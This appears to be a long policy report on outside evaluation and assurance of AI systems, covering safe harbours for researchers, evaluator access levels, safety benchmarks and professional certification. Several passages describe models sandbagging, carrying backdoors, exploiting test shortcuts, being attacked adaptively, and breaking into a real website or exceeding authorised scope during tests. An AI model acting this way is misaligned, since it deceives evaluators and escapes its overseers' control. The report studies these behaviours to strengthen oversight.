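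Some of the lessons carry over well. The risk of a language model depends on the product around it, just as the risk of a nanoparticle depends on whether it ends up in a phone or a medicine. Microsoft therefore wants evaluators to test finished systems as well as the models inside them. Amanda Craig Deckard, who works on public policy there, said in the last episode of the Microsoft podcast that good practice was even less developed for testing whole systems than for testing models. She also argued that standard methods help small firms, which cannot afford to design their own.

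Medicine also has a useful approach to effects that take years to appear. Regulators sometimes approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. In the Microsoft episode on drugs and devices, Atalla said that AI evaluators already rely on similar substitute measures, often by default, when they treat a behaviour in the laboratory as a sign of later harm. Just as drug regulators have to ask whether tumour size predicts survival, AI evaluators would have to ask whether laboratory behaviour predicts later harm. To find out, they would have to follow people who use the systems.

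One-off approval of the kind used for drugs suits AI poorly, because a developer may update a model within weeks, while a drug company cannot quietly alter an approved pill. Timo Minssen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, told the same podcast that regulators of medical devices with self-updating software need ways to detect changes and respond quickly. An update might justify a lower risk category if it has made the device more accurate. *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023), a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already urged US agencies to set up procedures for retesting AI systems as they change.

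Large clinical trials suit AI even less well, at least as a condition of release, because they can last years, and the developer may have replaced the model several times by then. Atalla suggested running long studies in the background, to learn about slow effects without delaying each release. But according to Craig Deckard, drug companies do not always carry out the monitoring that regulators require after a drug goes on sale, partly because the incentives favour testing before approval and regulators have few resources.

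Aviation offers a compromise. When an aircraft has a novel feature that existing standards do not cover, the US Federal Aviation Administration writes "special conditions" for it. *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms*, from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications, suggests that this approach might extend to AI. It would suit a new type of system better than a monthly update, because someone has to write the conditions each time.

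Two of the case studies indicate that a test's credibility depends on more than the tester's skill. Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *The History and Evolution of Testing in Pharmaceutical Regulation*, trace the huge volume of drug trials to the state's power to keep a drug off the market. Judge, in *The Evolving Use of Bank Stress Tests*, argues that in 2009 US regulators could rigorously test whether banks would survive a deeper recession because Congress had already provided $700 billion, some of which could rescue any bank that failed. Without that money, publishing bad results might have made the crisis worse. Better training and certification would not solve this part of the problem, because they cannot give AI evaluators a veto or a rescue fund.

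### Finding people who can do the work

In Singapore, a pilot scheme paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations used it for tasks such as summarising medical reports, screening job applicants and giving road-safety advice. The AI Verify Foundation (2025), which published the results, concluded that the human expert was "still paramount" for effective testing. Even with automated tools, testing still required people who understood both the system and its setting.

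By 2026 this had become a common demand. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, which appeared on the OECD's AI policy website but represents only its authors' views, lists "qualified examiners" among the things evaluation needs. Its other steps are to balance common standards with local languages and uses, test throughout a system's life, tailor tests to each company's role, and involve many countries and groups in developing evaluations. It suggests learning from assurance in financial services but does not specify what would qualify an examiner.

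The arguments for professionalising do not rest on evidence of a shortage of evaluators, such as unfilled posts, long waiting lists or rising fees. Brown told Fathom that clients cannot tell which firms are competent, and that an impressive LinkedIn profile does not prove that someone has done the work. Large companies therefore turn to a handful of well-known names. A trustworthy credential would help clients recognise good evaluators even if there were plenty of them, but it might make a real shortage worse by keeping some of them out.

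It is also unclear what a single credential could certify. Someone who can test a model for dangerous chemistry may know nothing about insurance claims, and Chowdhury stresses that much of the necessary expertise comes from the field where the system will be used. A general certificate could cover the measurement and reporting skills common to all evaluations, but teams would still need people from other professions, such as chemists, doctors and hiring managers.

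### Whether there is anything sound to standardise

All these proposals face the objection that the field may not yet know enough to set standards. Fathom, which supports accreditation, admits that in many areas nobody knows how to measure a system whose behaviour varies randomly and with context. A standard could make poor methods compulsory, and a certificate could show only that its holder has learned them.

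Computer security, perhaps the closest of Microsoft's eight fields to AI, partly supports this objection. Experts began looking for security standards in the 1960s, when several people first shared one computer. In *Cybersecurity Standards and Testing*, Baker calls sixty years of setting standards and testing against them "at best a partial success". The US Defense Department's "Orange Book" of 1985 graded computers by how secure they were, and its supporters hoped that the whole industry would benefit. Schneier (2001) recounts in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* that testing was expensive, a few laboratories controlled it, and the grades did not suit civilian buyers.

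One response is to standardise the procedure and leave the choice of test open. Chowdhury favours this, and Wallach and colleagues in effect do too, because their framework can accommodate any concept. The AEF-1 standard takes the same approach. A standard can require evaluators to report their settings, start each trial with a clean system and say what they were trying to measure, even if nobody knows the best test of reasoning. Such rules would also help the science improve, because other researchers could find mistakes.

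Procedures have a weakness too, because people can follow them without achieving much. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) examines NIST, the US standards agency whose frameworks many companies use. On a Lawfare podcast, Choi described the agency's approach to cybersecurity, software and AI as an instruction to plan for risks, detect them and then remedy them. This approach doesn't specify how secure the result must be. New York's audit procedure did not stop some employers from publishing audits based on random scores.

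The objection is therefore much stronger against pass marks and compulsory tests than against rules on reporting. Microsoft's experts found that early decisions about testing were hard to reverse in all eight fields, so there is reason to start with rules that would do little harm if wrong. Practitioners disagree about whether an imperfect standard is better than none. The same caution applies to training. El Filali and Bedar observe that benchmarks that once stayed useful for years now do so for only months, so a certificate in running particular benchmarks would soon be out of date. Knowing how to detect a wrong score should remain useful for longer.

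## Companies and academics as evaluators, from 2024

Most of what a trained evaluator needs belongs to AI companies. They have the unreleased models, the records of how people use the released ones, and the computing power for large tests. According to Hatheway's commentary *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

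Academics have no product to sell and can usually publish what they find. They also include experts in psychiatry, law, linguistics and other subjects in which an AI company may have few. But they have less money and time, and many depend on companies for computing power. Hatheway thinks this dependence influences the questions they ask. Since 2024, academics and companies have tried to work out how to combine their strengths.

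### The October 2024 workshop

On 28 October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton held an online workshop with Chowdhury's company, Humane Intelligence, on outside evaluation. Chowdhury gave the opening speech. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), she objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

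Four speakers worked for companies that build or host AI models: Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, Victoria Westerhoff of Microsoft and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Deborah Raji, who had led the comparison of 13 audit schemes, spoke about auditing. Most of the others came from computer security or its law and policy: Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, Jonathan Spring of the US cybersecurity agency, Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council and Amit Elazari of OpenPolicy.

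Many speakers from both sides wanted legal protection for evaluators, more standard procedures and a shared vocabulary. Carlini used to be a penetration tester, someone who breaks into a client's software to find its weaknesses. Penetration testers have rules for whom to tell about a flaw and when. After finding a flaw in an AI model, Carlini just wrote a paper and put it online. It was unclear whom else to tell, because a flaw in one company's model also affects every firm that builds products on it. Ahmad said companies had no clear framework for deciding which outside evaluators to trust, and on which subjects.

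The speakers disagreed about how much to borrow from computer security. Ellis thought finding flaws in AI was very similar to finding them in other software, and McIlvenny said secure development practices would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Chowdhury thought AI was harder to test, because its behaviour varies and it is difficult to identify a harm and trace its cause. The question has legal consequences because, as Geiger pointed out, existing law deals with security testing and may not protect a researcher who studies bias or harmful answers.

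### Permission to test

The organisers had already proposed a safe harbour for researchers whose tests break a company's terms of service. To find out whether a chatbot will write hate speech, for example, a researcher has to ask it to, which the terms usually forbid. The company can then close the researcher's account or even sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its software plagiarised pictures.

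Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to offer two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who follow agreed rules. The legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue good-faith researchers under US hacking or copyright law. The technical one would commit it to try not to suspend their accounts and to restore any it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or taking their data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

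One worry is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person had done, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it. This test works for a lawsuit, which comes afterwards, but a company that sees suspicious prompts has to decide immediately whether to block the account. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies set up a transparent appeals process. Neither would protect a researcher from criminal charges, which a company cannot waive.

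The protection a safe harbour gives researchers also depends on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic, which already had safe harbours for conventional security research, reserved that decision for themselves. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important thing to change. They compared the policies of seven developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection, according to a Stanford HAI policy brief. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal.

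It is hard to tell how much research the threat of punishment has prevented. Longpre and colleagues relied partly on informal conversations with people who had chosen to do such research anyway, and withheld most details of the suspensions to keep the researchers anonymous. Geiger told the workshop that real examples would help persuade lawmakers.

Protection has since improved a little. The US Library of Congress, which decides on exemptions from digital copyright law, ruled that some ways of testing AI, including getting round limits on use and signing up again after a ban, do not break that law. But it refused to create an exemption for researchers (Dark Reading, *Library of Congress Offers AI Legal Guidance to Researchers*). *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) introduced a further plan by 34 authors, which included a standard form for reporting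 flaws, rewards for finding them, and a centre that would solve Carlini's problem by passing each report to every company affected.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a ready-made safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises not to sue, waives some of its terms of service and supports the researcher if someone else brings a claim, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). HackerOne says the text covers unintended outputs and ways around safety measures, so it goes beyond conventional security. But adoption is voluntary, and the text applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a post on the Disclose.io blog, found that none of ten US state bills on frontier AI included a safe harbour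 for security researchers who use AI models in their work.

### What evaluators can learn at each level of access

A safe harbour protects people who test a product that is already on sale, but it doesn't let them see inside the model or test it before release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) therefore proposed three levels of access that companies could offer. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time, and includes everything in the level before.

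| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Send prompts, read answers and the chain of thought, use versions without trained-in refusals, switch filters on and off | Hidden instructions given to the model, topics in its training data, how well its filters work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Train the model further on chosen examples, see how probable it considers each word | Details of the company's own test methods and of the model's tools | At least 20 business days |
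| AL3 ("white-box") | Read and alter the model's internal calculations | Full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can supply a missing step in a dangerous laboratory procedure. At AL1, the evaluator can only ask and see what comes back. If the model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of missing it in 100 independent attempts is:

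0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

At AL2, the evaluator can see the probability the model assigns to the right answer, and so can detect a one-in-a-thousand chance of that answer without sampling until it appears. The evaluator can also give the model a little extra training to test whether this brings out an ability it does not normally show, which prompting alone cannot establish. The result matters if the developer plans to let customers train their own versions.

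A model might also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. An AL1 evaluator may catch this if the intention appears in the model's chain of thought. At AL3, evaluators can search the model's internal activity for patterns associated with dishonesty, even when the text shows no sign of it. Charnock and colleagues expect AL3 to give the most accurate results, but the evidence comes from models that anyone can download. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed commercial model.

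More of one kind of access may not make up for a lack of another. For example, Charnock and colleagues think a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, would be very hard to find by prompting, even for an evaluator who had seen all the training data. Evaluators also need time to use their access, and many get less than even the 20 days of AL1.

Companies take a risk when they give evaluators more access to a model. The probabilities available at AL2 can reveal parts of its design, and Carlini had told the workshop about attacks that stole parts of a commercial model. A version without refusals would help a criminal. To limit these risks, a company can keep the model on its own servers and have evaluators work through a restricted connection or on its premises. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision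 to release a model depends on the result. They believe leading companies could already offer AL2. Because they worked from public documents, they may have missed access that companies grant privately.

### What developers and outsiders report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that outside evaluators report on social impacts in more detail, on average, than developers do. It compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models against 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant a report did not mention an evaluation of the subject, and 3 meant it gave enough detail for readers to understand the result.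 Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

These averages probably exaggerate the difference. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public rankings of models. A developer's report that ignored bias scored 0 for bias, but an outside study that ignored it would not have come up in the search. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, not how good the evaluation is.

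The subjects that outsiders cannot cover are more revealing. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it for bias, but only the developer knows how much it paid the people who labelled the data or how much electricity training used. About 8% of developers' reports mentioned working conditions, and outside sources hardly covered the subject. Reporting on environmental impact fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had published such figures before, so not knowing how to measure them is unlikely to be the main reason.

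Ten people who worked for developers explained some of this in interviews in September 2025. One said companies often ran such evaluations only if they helped to sell the product, affected business results or were compulsory. The same person said the political climate had led companies to play down bias. Another said companies left out environmental figures because they did not want to look bad. Outside evaluators are also selective, mostly studying popular American and Chinese models and leaving many others almost unexamined.

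### Published benchmarks and private tests

People who build safety benchmarks don't necessarily use them at work. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon, interviewed five people who had developed or maintained safety benchmarks for generative AI. They recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, spoke to each for about an hour between November 2025 and January 2026, and sorted the transcripts by theme. At the time, four participants worked in industry and one in academia, though two of the five had significant experience of both.

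Participants thought that safety benchmarks should measure progress and allow people to compare models, and one hoped they would help hold developers to account. But those in industry relied on red teaming, usage logs and user feedback, rather than published benchmarks, to judge the safety of real products. One participant suspected that companies publicised safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". Another had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any developer had adopted it.

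The participants all knew that benchmarks go out of date, but only one regularly updated his. He worked in industry, had more than ten years' experience and gave each new set of questions an estimated expiry date. An academic who studied mental health found it difficult to obtain the new data needed for an update. Another participant, who had heard nothing from users, had planned to keep improving his benchmark but lost the incentive. Several said that people abandon a benchmark once every model does very well on it, but there is no accepted rule for when to withdraw one.

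Participants also differed over how to handle disagreement among the people labelling the answers. The academic had organised training sessions and several rounds of labelling to get clinicians to agree on what counted as harmful. A participant in industry thought a benchmark should represent the disagreement, because people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes. In Wallach and colleagues' framework, this would be a choice about the definition.

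Because the sample included only one academic, the study cannot show how academics and company staff differ in general. It is more informative about why published benchmarks and companies' internal tests diverge over time. A company can learn from its product's users when a test no longer reflects reality, but someone who has published a benchmark may get no such feedback.

Li and colleagues want companies to publish outlines of their internal safety methods. They suggest that a body such as NIST collect information on who uses which benchmarks and pass it on to the developers. They also want companies and academics to agree on when to update or retire a benchmark. Publishing the outlines would be a small burden for companies, but interviews by Reuel and colleagues suggest that many would not do so without a commercial or legal reason.

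### What companies expect of outside evaluators

Leading developers say they want outside testing, within limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several of them, described its members' practices in a 2025 report on third-party assessments. Outsiders can check a developer's work by repeating its tests or examining its reasoning, look for risks with their own methods, or lend expertise the company lacks, for example in biosecurity. The Forum insists that such work complements a company's internal safety processes and cannot replace them.

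The Forum wants evaluators to receive only the information they need, and to show first that they can keep it secure. Charnock and colleagues start from the question an evaluator wants to answer and work out what access it requires. The two approaches conflict when an evaluator does not yet know what to look for, because the evaluator will then struggle to prove that a particular document is necessary. The Forum also says, without giving figures, that few people understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity, and it calls for training and accreditation.

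Confidentiality is the main drawback of these arrangements for academics. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside evaluators of unreleased models sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company must approve their publications, which it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The published extracts from its contracts treat all output from unreleased models as confidential. One extract lets researchers publish non-commercial work on the publicly available version of a model, but not on earlier versions. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, never makes payment depend on the result, and has approved detailed reports by METR and others.

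Academics who accept these terms gain access but lose some of their freedom to publish, which is much of what makes academic testing valuable. OpenAI has good reasons to check reports for dangerous details, but readers of approved reports cannot tell what it asked evaluators to remove, or whether it blocked other reports. NPR said outside evaluators face possible conflicts of interest and, without uniform rules, a "lopsided power dynamic".

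Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened the companies' case on security. Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking skills, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet connection, but had mistakenly left them connected. The target's made-up name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the site there. The UK's AI Security Institute had connected models to the internet deliberately and found 19 cases in which they went beyond what it had authorised, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026), which described both incidents, concluded that developers' own test environments also needed better security. The case for strict containment therefore applies as much to companies' own testers as to outside ones.

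The companies' third demand is that a test should suit the claim it supports. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is mainly about this demand, and especially about the "harness", meaning the tools, memory and instructions that surround a model during a test. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators should give it the best harness a capable user would have. To compare two models, they should keep the conditions the same. To test safeguards, they should attack as hard as a realistic opponent would.

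The playbook shows how much these choices matter. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers threw out successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In the UK institute's hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so such a score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

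This is sound advice on measurement, but academics with small budgets may struggle to follow it. They cannot keep raising the limit until performance stops improving, so their results are more likely to understate a danger. OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one test through Codex, its coding tool. That makes sense if customers use Codex, and evaluators can add other tests, but it gives OpenAI some influence over the method.

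### Joint projects

In some projects, companies and academics design the test together. The largest is AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots run by the nonprofit MLCommons with the AI Verify Foundation. The benchmark sends a chatbot prompts on 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and bad medical advice. Specialised AI models judge the replies, people check a small share of those judgements, and the chatbot receives a grade from Poor to Excellent (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025).

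The working group that designed AILuminate was open to anyone and made decisions by consensus. One of its three chairs worked at Google and the other two at universities, Stanford and Eindhoven. The paper's many other authors include staff of NVIDIA, Meta and Intel. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this arrangement provides more resources, for longer, than academia could alone. Outsiders supplied specialist knowledge for possible later versions. A psychiatry group at Stanford assessed replies about suicide for dangers that ordinary raters might miss. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 2,000 Hindi prompts on sex-related crimes and hate.

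Under this arrangement, companies also helped to write a test of their own products, and sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first results. MLCommons tries to limit the risk by keeping one set of prompts secret and giving developers another for practice. Developers may not train a chatbot simply to refuse the topics on the test, or advertise a grade for a system that differs from the one tested, and MLCommons can ban offenders permanently. Developers must also label results from withdrawn versions of the benchmark as obsolete, the sort of retirement rule that Li and colleagues' interviewees lacked.

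AILuminate still covers only part of what a safety team would want to know. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, so it misses dangers that develop over a long conversation. Its automatic judges make enough mistakes that a chatbot's margin of error can span more than one grade. In a related study, the company PRISM Eval adapted its attacks to the model's responses and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. A chatbot with a good grade may therefore still fail against a persistent attacker.

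The EvalEval coalition, short for "Evaluating Evaluations", studies how people evaluate AI and does not issue grades. It held a workshop on best practice in 2024, and Li and colleagues presented their interviews at another in 2026. The comparison by Reuel and colleagues was also an EvalEval project. Its lead authors came from Stanford, Hugging Face and Queen Mary University of London, and volunteers from many other institutions helped score the reports. Developers gave anonymous interviews, which let them say things about their employers that would not appear in a system card. Some authors disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations in the study, and the team scored every model and evaluation by the same procedure.

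Reuel and colleagues wanted a place to collect outside evaluations so that people could compare them. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes such a shared database, whose contributors agreed on a common format through open discussion. Each entry records who ran the test, on which model and with what settings. It can also include the model's individual answers, which would let outsiders check the scoring, but only if whoever ran the test is willing to share them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) uses the same format to build reports for readers.

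## What assessors said about becoming a profession, and the British plan, 2025 to 2026

A shared database can record how someone ran a test, but not whether they were competent to run it. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Groves and colleagues asked people who assess AI systems for a living, or who train and certify assessors, what their work would need to become a profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, published the answers in July 2025 in a discussion paper, *Going pro?* Two months later, the UK government published a plan to create such a profession.

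### Fifteen interviews

The researchers held 15 semi-structured interviews, using prepared topics but leaving room for follow-up questions. They wanted to know what AI assurance is for, what a professional industry of outsiders could add to it, and what it needs to work well. The participants came from auditing firms, organisations that test models, standards bodies and training providers. Several had already tried to organise the field. Ryan Carrier runs ForHumanity, which certifies auditors, and Gemma Galdón-Clavell and Shea Brown helped to found the algorithm auditors' association. Other participants included Jacob Appel, an auditor at ORCAA, and Christopher Painter, METR's head of policy.

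Fifteen interviews are enough to bring out arguments but too few to show how many assessors hold each view. Most of these participants also stood to gain if clients came to prefer professional assessors, and many suggested that their own organisation should write standards or issue certificates. None of the organisations that Groves and colleagues name is an AI developer or an ordinary client, so the people who would pay for a profession are largely missing. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial and that their interviewees' incentives may conflict. Given those incentives, the participants' enthusiasm for a profession is unsurprising, but their doubts about certificates are more informative because some came from people with a stake in certification.

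### Agreement on skills but not on the job

Participants broadly agreed that assurance should establish whether an AI system and the organisation behind it deserve trust, but they disagreed about what assessors should do to find out. Several people with experience in finance gave "audit" a precise meaning, which included a known standard, defined relations between the parties and consequences for a bad result. Others used the word for whatever service they sold, because clients understood it. From the interviews, Groves and colleagues could not identify a coherent set of activities that amounted to "AI assurance".

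The participants agreed more easily on skills. They named technical knowledge, especially of statistics and data science; knowledge of law and policy; and experience of risk management, which means finding and reducing threats to an organisation's goals. Someone with that experience would also know the difference between helping a client prepare for an audit and carrying one out, a distinction that some of New York's bias auditors had blurred.

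Participants preferred teams of specialists to generalists with a little knowledge of each subject, because hardly anyone can do all of the legal, statistical and risk work well. To assess a bank's loan software, for example, a lawyer would work out which kinds of unequal treatment the law forbids, a statistician would turn that into a test, and a risk specialist would check what the bank does when the software fails. Some participants would add social scientists because, as one auditor said, "you cannot code for a world you don't understand." A person who knows how discrimination works in housing markets is better placed to choose a fairness test for housing software.

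A small firm may not be able to afford a team of specialists, and a lawyer and a statistician who can't explain their work to each other may produce a worse assessment than either would alone. Teams also complicate professional certification, because certificates usually go to individuals. If competence belongs to the team, a client needs to know about the whole firm. Groves and colleagues note that a firm seeking accreditation might have to prove that its staff together have the necessary skills.

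The skills needed also vary with the system. Assessors of predictive software have fairly settled ways to measure bias, while those who test generative models have to vary the wording of their prompts and measure how much the answers change. One anonymous participant described the methods for evaluating agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for generative models. That was a guess in conversation, but even if the true figure were 40%, someone who had qualified by testing chatbots would have a lot to learn.

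### The criticism of ISO/IEC 42001

Participants agreed most on the need for shared standards. With a standard, the auditor and client both know in advance what evidence will be enough, and buyers can compare systems assessed by different firms. Several participants thought standards would also protect assessors' independence, because an auditor who applies somebody else's rules can more easily show that a finding is not just a personal opinion.

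Assessors were much less happy with the existing standards. Many criticised ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI. Auditors use it to check a company's procedures, such as how it assesses risks and who is responsible for them. The idea is that a well-run company is less likely to build a harmful product, but a certificate does not show how well any particular product performs.

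The critics' main complaint was that many of the criteria have a yes-or-no answer. For example, an auditor might have to check that a company assesses how its AI systems affect people. A company that has an employee fill in a form in an hour would comply, and so would one that spends three months testing the system, interviewing people who use it and fixing what they complain about, because both have a process. One AI auditor told Groves and colleagues that it was possible to meet some criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount", and thought the standard was of little use if the gap between the two was very large.

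Participants also found the standard too vague, because it covers every industry. Two assessors in finance might interpret the same requirement differently, and one in healthcare might read it a third way. Each assessor then decides what is acceptable, which undermines the consistency and independence that participants wanted from standards. One participant expected AI standards to become more exact over time, as building codes did when they defined "triple-pane glass". Another suggested templates for familiar uses such as hiring or content moderation. A template for software that detects abusive posts could later help assessors check a chatbot's replies.

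The alternative to yes-or-no checks is to judge how well a company carries out an impact assessment. This is also difficult, because it takes time and expertise and the right answer depends on the company. Groves and colleagues conclude that both kinds of check are probably useful, as long as the field makes clear what each can achieve. They did not compare the products of certified and uncertified companies, so the interviews do not show whether the standard reduces harm.

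Much of the danger is that people may misread the certificate. In a British survey that the paper cites, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools needed certification before going on sale. People who believe this could easily mistake a certificate for good management for proof that a product works. Some certifiers already sell management certification and product testing separately. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), which certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, launched three further AI assessments, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One tests whether a finished chatbot or summarising tool gives correct and consistent answers.

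### Whether a poor standard is better than none

Participants disagreed about what to do until better standards exist. Some wanted to adopt imperfect ones to give the field a common direction and get companies used to assessment. Others thought that even a short period under bad standards would turn assurance into a box-ticking exercise and damage the credibility of everyone who did it. They were similarly divided over New York City's Local Law 144. Many considered its bias formula an inadequate measure of risk, but some still valued the law for making audits normal.

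Much depends on whether anyone will replace the first version of a standard. Larson's account of professions suggests why Microsoft's experts found early decisions about testing so hard to reverse. People who have paid to qualify under one standard, or who sell audits against it, lose money if it changes.

Waiting also has a drawback, because it leaves clients to choose between firms that each use their own methods. The field might not learn much in the meantime, either. Researchers know a good deal about how bias audits go wrong because New York's law made some of them public. A voluntary standard with a fixed date for revision would provide similar lessons and give fewer people a reason to defend its mistakes. Groves and colleagues similarly think that uncertainty about what works should not delay assurance, but they want institutions that can change course as evidence accumulates.

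One interviewee offered the seat belt as a model. A Volvo engineer designed the three-point belt in 1959. Volvo ran crash tests to show that the belt worked and waived its patent rights, and other manufacturers adopted the design. Britain required manufacturers to fit seat belts from 1965 and drivers to wear them from 1983. The evidence came before the rule, so the rule did not lock in a bad design.

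AI assessors are in a harder position than Volvo was. Everyone agreed on what a seat belt was for, and a crash test comes close to measuring how well it does that. It is not obvious what a test of a chatbot's fairness or safety should measure. Relying on companies' own tests is also risky. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency exposed Volkswagen for fitting diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions only under test conditions.

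### What a certificate would prove

Nearly all the participants wanted some form of certification or accreditation. They expected it to help assessors sell their services, reassure clients and keep out people without the necessary skills. But clients who can't judge an assessor may not be able to judge the assessor's certificate either. One participant with an interest in certification said that some certificates "just look nice" while others reflect real ability, and that it is hard to tell them apart.

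Experienced assessors may not want a certificate. One participant said many people "in the trenches" already had plenty of expertise and did not need another qualification. If experienced assessors don't get certified, clients could come to see the certificate as a sign of a beginner and ignore it. A scheme could reduce this risk by offering experienced people a separate level, as one interviewee suggested.

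Certificates can also go out of date when the technology or the law changes, so their content has to be general enough to last but precise enough to mean something. Someone with a general certificate may feel qualified to approve a system in medicine or finance without understanding the field. Separate certificates for every country would be impractical, so Groves and colleagues suggest that countries recognise one another's. They leave open whether, for instance, a certificate for checking compliance with Colorado's AI law would also cover the EU's AI Act.

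Participants generally thought that a government or national accreditation scheme should back whoever issues the certificates, so that no firm could run the system for its own benefit. One proposed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) for the British market. Two wanted regulators to penalise people who broke the profession's rules. Without such penalties, an assessor could pass an examination once and keep benefiting from it however poor their later work was.

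### Law, customers and the demand for assessors

The interviewees expected laws and customers to do more to create a profession than assessors' own ideals. One wanted governments to make annual audits compulsory from 2027, and to announce this early enough for auditors to train and companies to prepare. Another thought that strict rules favoured the largest firms, and that the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms, had in effect given the market to the "Big 4" consultancies.

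Most doubted that governments would pass many such laws, since politicians in Britain and the United States were then talking about deregulation. That left customers to ask for certification. One participant described how a multinational consulting firm had asked a small supplier to get certified. Certification was hard work, but it allowed the supplier to do business with the firm's competitors too. Investors, insurers and companies that buy AI systems might make similar requests.

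It isn't clear how strong this demand is. Groves and colleagues cite evidence from British regulators that demand for outside assurance has lagged behind supply. A year later, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the trade association techUK described demand as real and growing, and the lack of a credible profession as the problem. techUK represents technology companies, including firms that sell assurance, so it has an interest in that diagnosis. Both claims could be true if clients want assurance in principle but don't trust the firms that offer it enough to pay. A better credential would help in that case, but it would do little where potential clients don't see the need for assurance.

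### Seven recommendations

Groves and colleagues ended with seven recommendations:

- Practitioners should separate the skills that every assessor needs from those that belong to one sector or type of system.
- Certification should consist of modular tracks, which people can combine and add to over time.
- Governments should support training in assurance and include it in national plans for skills.
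- Standards bodies should write narrow standards for particular systems and uses as well as general ones.
- The profession should serve organisations that buy and adapt AI, not just the companies that develop it.
- Standards, certificates and training should show how assurance helps a client's business as well as how it holds the client to account.
- The field should build a strong ethical culture, for example through codes of conduct and regular professional gatherings.

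The modular tracks are the most specific proposal. One track might cover technical testing, another risk management and a third the law. The paper's model is privacy certification, where people often start with a general certificate from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, and can add one in healthcare. Assessors would also have to renew their qualifications, as toxicologists do every five years. Modules would address two of the interviewees' worries, because an assessor could replace an outdated module without starting again, and a client in healthcare could ask for the healthcare module. But clients already struggle to tell the few existing certificates apart, and modules would add more.

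The advice to appeal to clients' business interests is the most awkward. A scanner that misses cancers in older women is dangerous and also a bad product, so an assessor who finds the fault helps both patients and the manufacturer. But the interests of the public and the client sometimes conflict, as with the environmental figures that some developers leave out of their reports. Groves and colleagues recognise this and ask assessors to balance the two, but an assessor who depends on repeat business will find that difficult without outside rules.

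### Why Britain began with people

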